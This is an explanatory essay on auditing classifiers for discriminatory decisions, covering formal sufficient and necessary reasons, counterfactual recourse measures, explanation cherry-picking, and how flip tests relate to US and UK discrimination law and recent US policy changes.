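$$(G\text{ and }E)\ \text{or}\ (G\text{ and }M)\ \text{or}\ (G\text{ and }R).$$

$G$ means having good grades, $E$ passing the entrance exam, $M$ being male and $R$ coming from a rich hometown. $M$ and $R$ are protected.

| Applicant | Good grades | Passed exam | Male | Rich hometown | Decision |
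|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Admitted |
| Lisa | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Admitted |
| Heather | Yes | No | No | Yes | Admitted |
| Nancy | Yes | No | No | No | Rejected |

Bob's admission has two sufficient reasons, $\{G,M\}$ and $\{G,R\}$. Both contain a protected feature, so the decision is biased in his favour. Nancy has the same grades and exam result but neither advantage, and the college rejects her. An auditor who changed one attribute at a time would miss the bias, because Bob is still admitted if only his sex or only his hometown changes.

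Lisa's sufficient reasons are $\{G,E\}$ and $\{G,R\}$. The first has no protected feature, so her admission is unbiased, and no change to her sex or hometown would reverse it. The second contains the protected feature $R$, so the classifier must make a biased decision about someone else. This follows from their Theorem 5, which states that a classifier makes at least one biased decision if and only if some decision has a sufficient reason that contains a protected feature.

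Lisa's case shows why. Because $\{G,R\}$ contains nothing unnecessary, $G$ alone doesn't guarantee admission, so the college must reject somebody with good grades. Nancy is such a person. If she came from a rich hometown, she would have both characteristics in $\{G,R\}$, and the college would have to admit her. She would then be identical to Heather, so the two women differ only in hometown, a protected feature.

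An auditor can therefore discover bias in a classifier from one fair decision. But a fair decision whose reasons contain no protected features doesn't show that the classifier's decisions about other people are fair. For example, if an applicant passed the exam but has poor grades, the grades are the only sufficient reason for the rejection, so the explanation doesn't reveal the advantage the college gives to men.

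### Checking a decision with a circuit

A decision can have exponentially many sufficient reasons, so listing them all may be impractical. Darwiche and Hirth avoid this by first compiling the classifier, which means translating it into a circuit of "and" and "or" gates that makes the same decisions. In their circuits, every "or" gate splits on one feature, and the parts that meet at an "and" gate have no features in common. Writing $\wedge$ for "and", $\vee$ for "or" and $\neg$ for "not", the admissions rule becomes

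$$G\wedge\big[E\vee(\neg E\wedge D)\big],\qquad D=M\vee(\neg M\wedge R).$$

The check for one person takes three steps:

1. **Consensus.** Each split has the form $(X\wedge\mu)\vee(\neg X\wedge\nu)$. Add $\mu\wedge\nu$ as a further option. This changes no decisions, because when $\mu$ and $\nu$ both hold, the output is 1 whatever the value of $X$. Here $D$ becomes $D'=M\vee(\neg M\wedge R)\vee R$, and the circuit becomes $G\wedge[E\vee(\neg E\wedge D')\vee D']$.
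2. **Filtering.** Replace every statement that is false for the person with 0. For Lisa, $\neg E$ and $M$ are false, which leaves $G\wedge(E\vee R)$. For Bob, $E$ and $\neg M$ are false, which leaves $G\wedge(M\vee R)$. The filtered circuit contains all of a person's sufficient reasons in compact form.
3. **Evaluation.** Set the remaining statements about unprotected features to 1 and those about protected features to 0. Lisa's circuit gives $1\wedge(1\vee 0)=1$, so some sufficient reason does without protected features and her admission is unbiased. Bob's gives $1\wedge(0\vee 0)=0$, so his admission is biased.

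Consensus is necessary because filtering alone can lose reasons. Without it, Lisa's circuit would shrink to $G\wedge E$ and lose the reason that reveals the classifier's bias. For a rejection, the auditor uses a circuit for the opposite decision.

Each step goes through the circuit once, so the time is proportional to the circuit's size, however many sufficient reasons there are. With two protected features, an auditor could get the same answer by submitting four versions of the application. The circuit is more useful when there are many protected features, since 30 yes-or-no features have more than a billion combinations.

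Some circuits can also be used to check a whole classifier for biased decisions. An ordered binary decision diagram, for example, is a flowchart that tests features in a fixed order. Once identical parts are merged and tests that make no difference are removed, a feature remains in the diagram only if at least one decision depends on it. If no protected feature remains, the classifier never makes a biased decision in this sense.

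### Later results on reasons

Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, extend the approach to numerical features and to more than two possible decisions. A decision tree compares a number, such as an income, only with fixed thresholds, so they replace each number with the interval it falls in. For trees and similar flowcharts, they give a formula that produces all the sufficient reasons for the decision about a person in compact form, without a separate compilation step.

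They also study necessary reasons, which are minimal sets of characteristics that can reverse the decision if they all change in the right way. Bob's necessary reasons are $\{G\}$ and $\{M,R\}$, so he would lose his place if his grades were poor, or if he were a woman from a poorer town. A decision is biased exactly when at least one of its necessary reasons consists only of protected features, as $\{M,R\}$ does.

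With yes-or-no features, the shortest necessary reasons correspond to the closest counterfactual explanations if distance is the number of features that change. Bob's shortest necessary reason is $\{G\}$. If he saw only the closest counterfactual explanation, he would learn that his grades mattered but nothing about his sex or hometown, even though the decision is biased.

Darwiche and Ji's method finds all the shortest necessary reasons quickly. Finding the shortest sufficient reasons is hard even for decision trees, but their algorithm usually took milliseconds. With a limit of one minute per decision, it ran out of time on 37 of the 13,963 decisions tested, which came from 15 classifiers, compared with 2,222 for a standard method.

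Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, identify five types of counterfactual explanation and prove that no method can have every desirable property. For example, when features can take more than two values, no method can always find a part of someone's record where *every* possible change alters the decision. If a lender attributes a refusal to an applicant's occupation, some other occupations may also lead to a refusal. They find that nearly all existing methods produce one type of explanation, changes that alter the decision as long as everything else stays the same. They also call these changes "sufficient reasons", although Darwiche and Hirth use that term for reasons that keep the decision the same.

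### Where the exact check stops

Exact explanations require a circuit, and building one requires white-box access. Darwiche (2020), in *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*, lists Bayesian networks, random forests and some kinds of neural network among the classifiers that researchers can compile into circuits. A random forest is easy to write as a logical formula, but turning the formula into a suitable circuit may take too much time or memory. A check that takes time linear in the size of the circuit is still slow if the circuit is exponentially large. One classifier in Darwiche and Ji's tests had only 46 yes-or-no features, but its diagram had 3.7 million nodes.

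A guarantee that covers every possible input also covers unrealistic ones. Darwiche describes a compiled neural network that distinguishes images of the digits 0 and 1 with almost 99% accuracy. For one image of a 0, a sufficient reason consists of three white pixels out of 256. If these pixels are white, the network classifies the image as a 0, even if the other 253 pixels form a perfect 1 or random noise. Similarly, the pair of applicants that proves a classifier biased may include someone who could not exist.

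The result also depends on which features the auditor lists as protected. If only sex is listed, Bob's admission counts as unbiased, because $\{G,R\}$ no longer contains a protected feature. Like any test that flips only the protected attribute, the check misses proxies unless the auditor lists them too. Darwiche and Hirth allow this and mention zip codes as an example of a protected feature. But listing a proxy tests only whether decisions depend on it. If hair length were listed, a hiring rule that uses it would fail the check even if men and women wore their hair equally long, because the circuit contains no information about who has which features.

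## Using explanations to compare how groups are treated

An auditor has to compare explanations for many rejected women and men to find out whether a lender treats women worse than men, because an explanation of one refusal does not show this. The comparison can reveal differences that a flip test does not detect between people who all received the same decision.

### Counting the features in explanations

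*PreCoF* (Goethals, Martens and Calders, 2023) counts how often each feature appears in the explanations for people's rejections. It starts with a model that uses the protected attribute and applies the attribute-only flip to the people the model rejects.

They then delete the protected attribute, train a new model and look for proxies. For each rejected person, they change one feature at a time and note which changes lead to acceptance. They try a fixed set of values: the deciles for a numerical feature, and up to ten common categories for any other. For each feature $j$, they compute

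$$\text{PreCoF}(j)=\text{CoF}(j,s)-\text{CoF}(j,ns),$$

where $\text{CoF}(j,s)$ is the share of rejected people in the protected group for whom changing $j$ alone is enough, and $\text{CoF}(j,ns)$ is the same share among other rejected people.

In the paper's worked example, a model predicts that a pupil will fail if the pupil attends School 2 or has a low IQ. Four of the five girls get this prediction. All four have a high IQ and attend School 2, so changing only the school would reverse the prediction for all of them. Three of the five boys also get it, one because of his IQ, one because of his school and one because of both. Changing only the school would reverse the prediction for one of these three, and changing only the IQ would reverse it for another. School therefore scores $1-\tfrac13=\tfrac23$, and IQ scores $0-\tfrac13=-\tfrac13$.

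Hobby correlates with gender more strongly than any of the pupils' other features, but it scores zero because the model doesn't use it. A transparency report could have ranked it first.

Goethals and colleagues applied the method to random forests trained on five data sets. The table shows the top feature for each data set and how the gap in favourable predictions changed as they removed inputs.

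| Data | Protected group | Top feature | Gap with protected attribute (points) | Gap without it | Gap without it or the top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census income | Women | Marital status | 17.0 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| Young offenders, Catalonia | Foreigners | National group | 17.5 | 11.9 | 1.0 |
| Violent crime by community | Black communities | Births to never-married parents | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
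| School grades | Girls | School | 4.3 | 11.5 | 6.6 |
| Law school | Non-white students | LSAT score | 15.9 | 14.3 | 7.5 |

The Catalan figure of 11.9 points is doubtful, because the rates printed beside it, 81.2% and 75.2%, differ by only 6 points.

In the census data, removing marital status made almost no difference. The model could still use another feature, relationship status, whose value "husband" occurs only among men. For many women, the explanation was that the model would have predicted a high income if they had been husbands.

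The school data show why an auditor needs both counts. When the model used gender, three boys would have received a better prediction as girls, and no girl would have received one as a boy. But girls more often attended the school with lower average grades, which counted against them even though their grades were higher on average (12.25 against 11.41). Using gender probably let the model correct for part of this, since removing it increased the gap from 4.3 to 11.5 points.

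Unlike Black and colleagues, Goethals and colleagues deliberately allow unrealistic inputs. If every man in a hiring data set were tall and every woman short, a search limited to realistic inputs could not find that a rejected woman would have been hired if she were taller. Goethals and colleagues leave it to policymakers and legal experts to decide whether a feature such as height is justified for a particular job.

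The method needs enough rejected people in both groups. In the Catalan data, changing foreign status alone would have helped 7 of 28 foreigners, which is a small sample to generalize from. The crime model never rejected a community outside the protected group, so there were no rejections to compare with the protected group's.

A more basic limitation is that the count considers only single changes. In data on criminal defendants, every feature appeared more often in the explanations of defendants who were not African-American. They were closer to the threshold, so one change was more often enough to give them a favourable prediction. The count therefore made every feature seem less important for African-American defendants, even though they were further from a favourable prediction.

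### The distance to approval

Measuring how far rejected people are from approval avoids this problem. Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019), in *CERTIFAI*, call the average distance a group's burden:

$$\text{Burden}(g)=\mathbb{E}_g\,[d(x,c^*)].$$

Here $c^*$ is the closest input to $x$ found that gets a different decision. Their tool finds it by evolutionary search and needs only black-box access.

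Suppose a lender receives four applications from each of two groups and approves anyone who earns at least £40,000. Incomes are in thousands of pounds.

| Group | Rejected | Approved | Approval rate | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36, 38 | 45, 50 | 50% | 3 |
| B | 20, 24 | 45, 50 | 50% | 18 |

Demographic parity holds, and so does equalized odds if the approved applicants are exactly those who would repay. A flip test that pairs people by income rank finds no flips, because both people in each pair get the same decision. Yet the average rejected person in group B needs a raise six times as large as the average rejected person in group A needs to be approved.

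von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, give a similar example with bell-shaped income distributions. Both groups have an average of zero, but one has a variance of 1 and the other a variance of 4. The classifier approves anyone above zero, which is also the correct decision for everyone. The average distance for rejected people is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, so it is about 0.8 in the first group and 1.6 in the second. The optimal transport map from the first group to the second doubles everyone's income, which never changes its sign, so again nobody flips.

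Conversely, two groups can have the same burden even though the lender approves 90% of one and 10% of the other, so comparing burdens cannot replace comparing approval rates.

Read literally, the formula for burden includes approved people, for whom $c^*$ is the nearest *rejected* profile, so an auditor measuring how hard it is to get approval has to leave them out. Sharma and colleagues also suggest comparing the groups' average "fitness", one divided by the distance, but this can give the opposite answer. If the distances are 1 and 9 in one group and 4 and 4 in another, the first group has the higher burden (5 against 4) but also the higher average fitness (0.56 against 0.25), which suggests the lender treats it better.

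A group's burden can rise when a lender approves more of its members. Suppose the group's rejected members earn £38,000, £36,000 and £20,000, so its burden is about 8.7. If the lender starts to approve the first two, the only person still rejected needs another £20,000, and the burden rises to 20. Comparing burden before and after a change to the classifier is therefore misleading unless the auditor follows the same people.

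### What an action causes

A distance treats each feature as if a person could change it without affecting the others. In reality, someone who earns more will probably also save more. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore replace the distance with the cost of the cheapest successful action in a structural causal model:

$$r(x)=\min_{\theta}\ \text{cost}(\theta;x)\quad\text{such that}\quad h(x_\theta)=1.$$

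Here $\theta$ is an action, such as raising one's income to a certain level, and $x_\theta$ is the person's profile after the action and its effects. The group measure is the largest difference in average cost between the rejected members of any two groups.

A lender might require income and savings to add up to at least £60,000. Two rejected applicants each earn £30,000, have saved £10,000, and can directly change only their income. If we measure only their distance from the lender's threshold, each needs another £20,000 of income. But each extra pound of income might also add 25p to savings in the first applicant's group, while members of the second group spend any extra income on supporting relatives. The first applicant would then need only £16,000 more income, because their savings would rise by the remaining £4,000, while the second would still need £20,000.

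Von Kügelgen and colleagues also define a stricter test, which compares a person's cost of recourse with that of their own causal counterpart. This resembles a flip test, but it compares how hard it is to get approved instead of comparing decisions. In the example with bell-shaped incomes, suppose group membership doubles the distance between a person's income and the average. Someone at −1 then has a counterpart at −2. The classifier rejects both, as counterfactual fairness requires, but the counterpart must raise their income twice as much to be approved.

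More generally, they prove that neither fair predictions nor fair recourse guarantees the other. In a case study on census income data, they find unequal recourse both between groups and for individuals. The cause of this inequality may lie in society, so they discuss remedies such as subsidies or tax breaks for one group as alternatives to changing the classifier. All of this depends on the causal model and has the same difficulties as the causal version of the flip test.

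### Searching for subgroups

An average over all women can hide a problem that affects only some of them. Kavouras, Tsopelas and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups*, search for such cases with a method called FACTS. It finds combinations of features that are common among rejected people, such as being married and aged 35 to 50, and treats each combination as a subgroup. It takes candidate actions from combinations that are common among accepted people. Within each subgroup, it compares how well the actions work for the protected groups, for example women and men. According to *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024), an overview of the field, FACTS ranks the subgroups by the bias detected and summarises each one.

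Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, adapt several of its measures. For a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$ and a group $G$ of rejected people, two of them are

$$\frac{1}{|G|}\#\{x\in G : h(a(x))=1 \text{ for some } a\in\mathcal{A}\}\quad\text{and}\quad \max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\frac{1}{|G|}\#\{x\in G : h(a(x))=1\}.$$

Under the first, each person chooses their own action. The second finds the single action that helps the most people. Another measure counts the actions that work for at least a share $\phi$ of the group.

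Suppose a subgroup contains ten rejected men and ten rejected women. Working longer hours would get six of the men and three of the women approved. A diploma would get two other men and five other women approved. If each person can choose either action, eight out of ten in each group can get approved. If everyone in a group must take the same action, at most six men and five women can. If an action must help at least half the group to count, each group has one action that counts. If it must help at least 60%, men still have one and women have none. An auditor could report equality or inequality from the same data, depending on the measure and the cutoff.

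A search of this kind also tests many subgroups. Even if 1,000 subgroups had no real difference between women and men, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 50 of them. An auditor should therefore check the worst subgroups on data the search did not use.

Ezzeddine and colleagues used these measures to produce explanations that serve both groups equally well. They trained classifiers with small gaps between groups on three data sets: census income, the Chicago police list and Alzheimer's diagnoses. A reinforcement learning agent, which improves by trial and error, then proposed up to five actions. They rewarded it for helping many people, helping both groups equally and keeping the changes small.

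In each full data set, the share of people who could succeed differed between the groups by at most 6 percentage points, but within clusters of similar people the difference reached 11.1 points. The agent always met the requirement to offer both groups the same number of widely effective actions, but on the Alzheimer's data only about 61% of each group could then succeed.

Some of these actions are impossible. In the police data, the two features that people can supposedly change are their age at their latest arrest and the trend in their criminal activity. In the medical data, one such feature is their score on a test of cognitive ability.

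The paper's comparison with older methods is more useful to an auditor. On the police data, one existing method found a valid explanation for 71.8% of one group and 40.1% of the other, while another method found one for everyone in both groups. Both methods were explaining the same classifier, so the 31.7-point gap came from the first method. An auditor should try a second method before reporting that a group lacks recourse.

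### Comparing the reasoning behind decisions

Two people can receive the same decision for different reasons. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* describes a lender that approves one applicant mainly for their credit score and income, and a financially similar applicant from another group mainly for their employment history and collateral. A flip test does not detect this difference because both applicants get the loan. The paper calls the difference hidden bias and measures it with a score named Counterfactual Explanation Consistency.

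The method pairs each person with a financially similar member of the other group who has the same true outcome. It then uses integrated gradients, a technique that divides a model's score among the features. Starting from a baseline profile $b$, it moves in a straight line to the person's profile $x$ and adds up each feature's effect along the way:

$$g_j=\int_0^1 f_j\big((1-t)\,b+t\,x\big)\,(x_j-b_j)\,dt.$$

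Here $f_j$ is the rate at which the score changes with feature $j$. Both people in a pair must have the same baseline, which is the average profile of those who share the first person's group and outcome. Otherwise, differences between the groups' averages would distort the comparison. If the first applicant earns \$60,000 in a group that averages \$50,000, and the second earns \$62,000 in a group that averages \$55,000, separate baselines give income a contribution of 10 for the first and 7 for the second. A shared baseline of \$50,000 gives 10 and 12.

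The final score compares the directions of the two lists of contributions, $g$ and $\tilde g$:

$$\Delta=\frac12\left\|\frac{g}{\|g\|}-\frac{\tilde g}{\|\tilde g\|}\right\|.$$

It is 0 when the features contribute in the same proportions and 1 when the contributions are exactly opposed.

On German credit data, an ordinary neural network and five methods designed for fairness had average scores between 0.54 and 0.56. Depending on the method, 68% to 92% of people had the same decision as their counterpart but different reasoning. Training a network to keep the score low reduced the average to 0.21 and the share with the same decision but different reasoning to 17%. On US mortgage records from 2024, the six comparison methods had average scores between 0.36 and 0.40, with about half of the people in the hidden bias category. The new training method reduced that share to 1%. The new method's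 average score on the mortgage records is 0.26 in the paper's text but 0.159 in its results table.

These shares are hard to interpret because the paper does not state how large a difference in contributions counts as different reasoning. The score can also be high when the model treats everyone alike. For example, a rule might add two standardised features with equal weight, with a baseline of (0, 0). If one person has the profile (0.1, 0) and their counterpart has (0, 0.1), they are almost identical, but their contributions come entirely from different features. The score is $\tfrac12\sqrt2\approx0.71$, higher than any average in the paper. Close matches therefore do not keep this kind of error small for people near the baseline, although the paper argues that they do.

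An auditor could estimate the size of this error by matching men with other men and computing the same score. The score from matching men with women would then suggest different treatment only to the extent that it exceeds this baseline. Integrated gradients also require the model's gradients, so an auditor with only black-box access usually cannot use this method.

In another of the paper's results, a network trained on the German data for accuracy and consistent reasoning had no gap in equalized odds. The paper attributes this to the consistent reasoning, but a simpler explanation is that the network approved everyone. In these data 70% of people are good credit risks, so a model that approved everyone would have no gap and an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.8235, exactly the network's score.

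### What an explanation adds to a query

Explanations can also reduce the number of queries an audit needs, because an exact counterfactual explanation can reveal much more than a yes-or-no answer. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of rules that remain possible, so finding the right one among 1,000 candidates can take at least ten queries.

Take the lender that adds twice an applicant's income to their years in the job, gives men 20 extra points and requires 100. Suppose that it explains each refusal with the closest approved profile of the same sex, measured in a straight line. A woman with an income of 30 and 20 years in the job learns that (38, 24) would have been enough. For a linear rule, the change of (8, 4) points in the direction of the weights, and the new profile lies exactly on the threshold. The auditor can therefore work out that women need

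$$2\cdot\text{income}+\text{years}\geq 100.$$

The lender also refuses a man with an income of 30 and 15 years in the job, and its explanation is (32, 16). The same calculation shows that men need only 80. Comparing the explanations for the two refusals therefore reveals the full advantage men receive, although the refusals alone don't suggest that sex matters.

This works because the auditor knows that the rule is linear and that the explanation is exactly the closest profile. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) found that, more generally, how much explanations reduce the number of queries varies greatly with the type of explanation and the family of classifiers. Their worst-case results are pessimistic, but in their experiments every type of explanation reduced the number significantly on average. They leave open what happens when the explanations are approximate or wrong.

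### Who chooses the explanation

An auditor can easily check that an explanation is valid by submitting the suggested profile, but would find it much harder to check that the explanation is the closest one, or that the company did not prefer it for some other reason. The woman in the example would get the loan if she earned £10,000 more, and also if she were a man. A lender that wanted to avoid a complaint would tell her only about the income.

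*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an outside auditor could detect cherry-picked explanations, and concludes that detection is extremely limited in practice. It is infeasible in almost all realistic settings if the auditor sees only the explanations. An auditor who also has the company's code and declared procedure can confirm that the procedure could have produced an explanation, but cannot rule out that the company withheld others. The usual quality measures don't help much, because explanations vary so much between runs that cherry-picked ones don't stand out.

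They therefore recommend limiting a company's choices in advance. Regulators in fields such as banking could set a standard procedure for generating explanations, including how to rank them and how to handle randomness. Goethals and colleagues test every feature in their own method for a similar reason, since this leaves a developer little freedom over which explanations appear.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that methods which explain a finished model from the outside can never certify that its reasoning is fair. But if changing only a protected attribute flips a decision, that still proves the decision depends on the attribute, whatever explanation the lender prefers. Auditors who can query the system should therefore generate their own explanations and treat a company's explanations as evidence only of what they include.

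### How people read explanations

Even an accurate explanation helps only if its reader recognises the problem. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) tested this by asking online workers to judge the fairness of predictions about whether defendants would reoffend. Each participant saw one of four styles of explanation, one of which stated which changes would have reversed the prediction, including a change of race where that was enough.

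These statements helped people notice that particular defendants had been treated unfairly. Explanations of how the model worked overall were less useful for this, and could make people more confident that the system was fair. Reactions also depended on what participants already thought about using algorithms for such decisions.

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Goyal, Baumler and colleagues compared models biased directly by a protected feature with models biased indirectly through a proxy. Explanations helped participants notice direct bias but not indirect bias. With either kind of bias, participants who saw explanations tended to agree more with the model's biased predictions. Telling participants that the model was biased and that the proxy correlated with the protected feature helped them recognise indirect bias and make fairer decisions.

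## What a changed decision proves about discrimination

Black and colleagues treat a flip as a reason to investigate further, and do not claim that everyone in a flipset is a victim of discrimination. A company may have a good enough reason for a difference between groups, such as the "business necessity" that US employment law recognises, and the flip test does not check for one. What investigators must establish depends on the kind of counterpart and on what counts as discrimination, which lawyers and philosophers still dispute.

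### Two kinds of error

Suppose an airline hires only pilots with at least 1,500 flying hours. Two women apply with 1,000 and 2,000 hours, and two men with 1,600 and 2,500. Optimal transport pairs the women with the men by rank, so the woman with 1,000 hours is matched with the man with 1,600. She is rejected and he is hired, which puts her in the flipset, but the airline has a safety reason for the rule and applies it to everyone. The older black people whom the Chicago audit matched with younger white people may be a similar case, if relying on age is justified there.

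Even a feature used for a good reason can lead to unfair decisions. Black and colleagues point out that relying on work experience may be unjustified if discrimination caused the difference in experience. If flying schools turned women away, the airline's rule still protects passengers, but it also passes on the schools' unfairness. An auditor can't tell from the hours alone whether this happened.

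The opposite error is to find no flip where there is wrongful discrimination. For example, a lender might avoid a district because most of its residents are black, and so refuse everyone who applies at a branch where all the applicants live in that district. Changing an applicant's race would not change the decision, and comparing matched black and white applicants at the branch would show no difference, because the policy also harms the district's white residents. A causal model would reveal the problem only if it included an effect of race on where people live.

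Discrimination can also be hidden in the training labels. Suppose a hospital offers extra care to patients whose predicted costs exceed £5,000, and its program learned from past costs. Doctors have often turned away members of group B, so a patient from that group who needed £8,000 of care last year received only £4,000 worth. The program predicts that she will cost £4,000 again and refuses her the extra care. It makes the same prediction for a member of group A who needed and received £4,000 of care. An auditor who matches people on recorded costs will find no flip, even though the patient from group B is much sicker.

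### Changing one thing at a time

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against discrimination at work, forbids employers from treating people worse "because of" their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lawyers call this disparate treatment. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, links "because of" to but-for causation, which means that the employer would have acted differently if the person's protected characteristic had been different.

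In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court applied the but-for test to employers who had fired workers for being gay or transgender. It described the test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes, which is almost a definition of the attribute-only flip. The Court imagined a man and a woman who are both attracted to men and otherwise alike. If the employer fires only the man, he would have kept his job had he been a woman, so his sex is a but-for cause.

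Justice Alito objected in dissent that these two employees also differ in sexual orientation. He thought the right comparison was with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired.

The same disagreement can arise when an auditor tests a database. Let $a$ be an employee's sex and $p$ the sex of the people they are attracted to, and suppose the employer fires anyone for whom $a=p$. If the database stores $a$ and $p$, changing $a$ alone reverses every decision, so the flip rate is 100%. If it instead stores $a$ and a column $o$ that records whether someone is gay, the rule becomes to fire anyone with $o=1$. Changing $a$ alone then never reverses a decision, so the flip rate is zero, even though the database contains the same facts and the employer fires the same people. The majority's comparison corresponds to the first database and Alito's to the second. Before trusting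 a flip rate of zero, an auditor should look for columns whose meaning depends on the protected attribute.

The House of Lords considered a similar case in *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). The council let people swim free once they reached state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James and his wife were both 61, but only he had to pay. The Lords held that this was direct discrimination because he would have swum free but for his sex. A flip test that changed his sex but not a column recording him as "below pension age" would have missed the discrimination.

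The Court also reasoned in *Bostock* that an employer who fires a woman for being insufficiently feminine and a man for being insufficiently masculine has discriminated twice. Flips in opposite directions therefore do not cancel out in law, although they do when an auditor takes a net count.

An employer can still be liable when the decision does not flip. In 1991 Congress made it unlawful for a protected characteristic to be a "motivating factor" in an employment decision, even if other factors contributed. Suppose a program hires anyone who scores at least 60, and a woman scores 40 but would have scored 55 as a man. The program rejects her either way, but her sex still counted against her. An auditor who sees only yes-or-no decisions cannot detect this. An employer who proves that it would have made the same decision anyway can limit the remedies but is still liable.

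A flip also doesn't always amount to disparate treatment, because courts usually look for a discriminatory motive. An employer who deliberately gives men extra points plainly has one. If a language model's decisions change when an auditor swaps the names on CVs, it is less clear that anyone at the company acted because of race.

### Unequal results and their justification

The other main theory of discrimination, disparate impact, does not require a motive. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), an employer required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither was significantly related to doing the job well, and both excluded black applicants disproportionately. The lower courts had found no intention to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that good intentions were not enough. As the Office of Legal Counsel summarises the current law, which Congress wrote into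 Title VII in 1991, a claim has three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

A hypothetical employer tests 400 women and 400 men. The women's scores are split equally among 40, 50, 60 and 70, and the men's among 50, 60, 70 and 80. The employer hires everyone who scores at least 60, which means 200 women and 300 men. The women's hiring rate is two thirds of the men's. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four fifths generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

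Matching adds nothing to this calculation. As with the eight applicants, any one-to-one matching gives a net number of flips equal to the gap in hiring, here 100. The matching affects only *which* women are in the flipset, and the claim doesn't depend on that.

Flips are more useful for finding the particular practice. If the program combines many features, a transparency report may suggest which requirement to challenge. The auditor can then rerun the decisions without that requirement to see whether the gap shrinks, and test alternatives for the third step in the same way. Black and colleagues defend their non-causal method partly by pointing to US and UK law, where a claim of disparate impact or indirect discrimination can succeed without proof that the protected status was the cause. They are right, but Title VII does require proof that the *practice* caused the disparity, and a list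 of matched pairs alone does not prove that.

In FlipTest's hiring experiment, the flip test identified rejected short-haired women whom many would consider unfairly treated, but it is hard to say what legal claim they would have. The classifier hired 30% of the women and 27% of the men, a ratio of nine tenths, which passes the four-fifths rule. The rejected women can't easily claim disparate impact on women, because women as a group did slightly better than men. They can't easily claim disparate treatment either, because the classifier would have penalised short-haired men in the same way. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that equal final results do not excuse a test that screens out one group along the way. But this classifier adds everything into one score, so there is no separate stage to challenge.

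British and EU law also treat justification as a separate step. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, indirect discrimination occurs when an employer applies the same rule to everyone, the rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, and the employer cannot show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. EU directives use a similar test. Direct discrimination generally has no such defence, except for age. An airline could defend a flying-hours requirement on safety grounds, but it could not use safety to justify directly treating women worse.

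In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic minority civil servants passed a promotion test less often than others, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the difference. However, the test would not have disadvantaged a candidate who failed because he didn't prepare or turn up, so courts still need to know whether it disadvantaged each claimant. Being in a flipset is poor evidence of that when another reasonable matching would put someone else there instead.

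### US federal policy since 2025

The White House's *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), an executive order issued in April, made it federal policy to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible and required all agencies to give its enforcement a low priority. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so the agencies have mostly changed their own regulations.

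Several have done so under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers organisations that receive federal money. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI rules in December. The Department of Labor's version of the change took effect on 2 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *Title VI Shift* (2026). The Education Department rescinded its standard later that month, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a similar final rule from the health department.

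In a comparable change for lenders, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's new credit rule expressly eliminates the "effects test", its name for disparate impact, from 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The consumer law group NCLC argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that this contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. In January, the federal housing department, HUD (2026), proposed removing its disparate impact rules and leaving the question to the courts. A later HUD notice extended the plan to its Title VI rules and still described both changes as proposals. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

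Employment is different because the text of Title VII includes disparate impact. On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, were unconstitutional. It argued that the guidelines pressured employers to make decisions based on race to avoid lawsuits. In its view, disparate impact should only help uncover practices that are probably intentional discrimination. It relied partly on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court interpreted part of the Voting Rights Act in a similar way.

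The opinion would make a claim harder to win at all three steps. Employers would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests would count as job-related unless someone proved otherwise. Claimants would need specific proof that the practice caused the disparity, and evidence of an alternative that works just as well. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* presents this as allowing businesses to hire based on performance.

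If courts adopted this reading, a flipset that arose from differences in test scores would be weak evidence of discrimination, but one that arose from hair length would still matter, because hair length has no plausible connection to most jobs. The opinion also treats a neutral-looking rule as intentional discrimination if the employer chose it to change the racial balance. By the same logic, men could object to the classifier in the hiring experiment, because its training method adjusted its weights to equalise the hiring rates of women and men.

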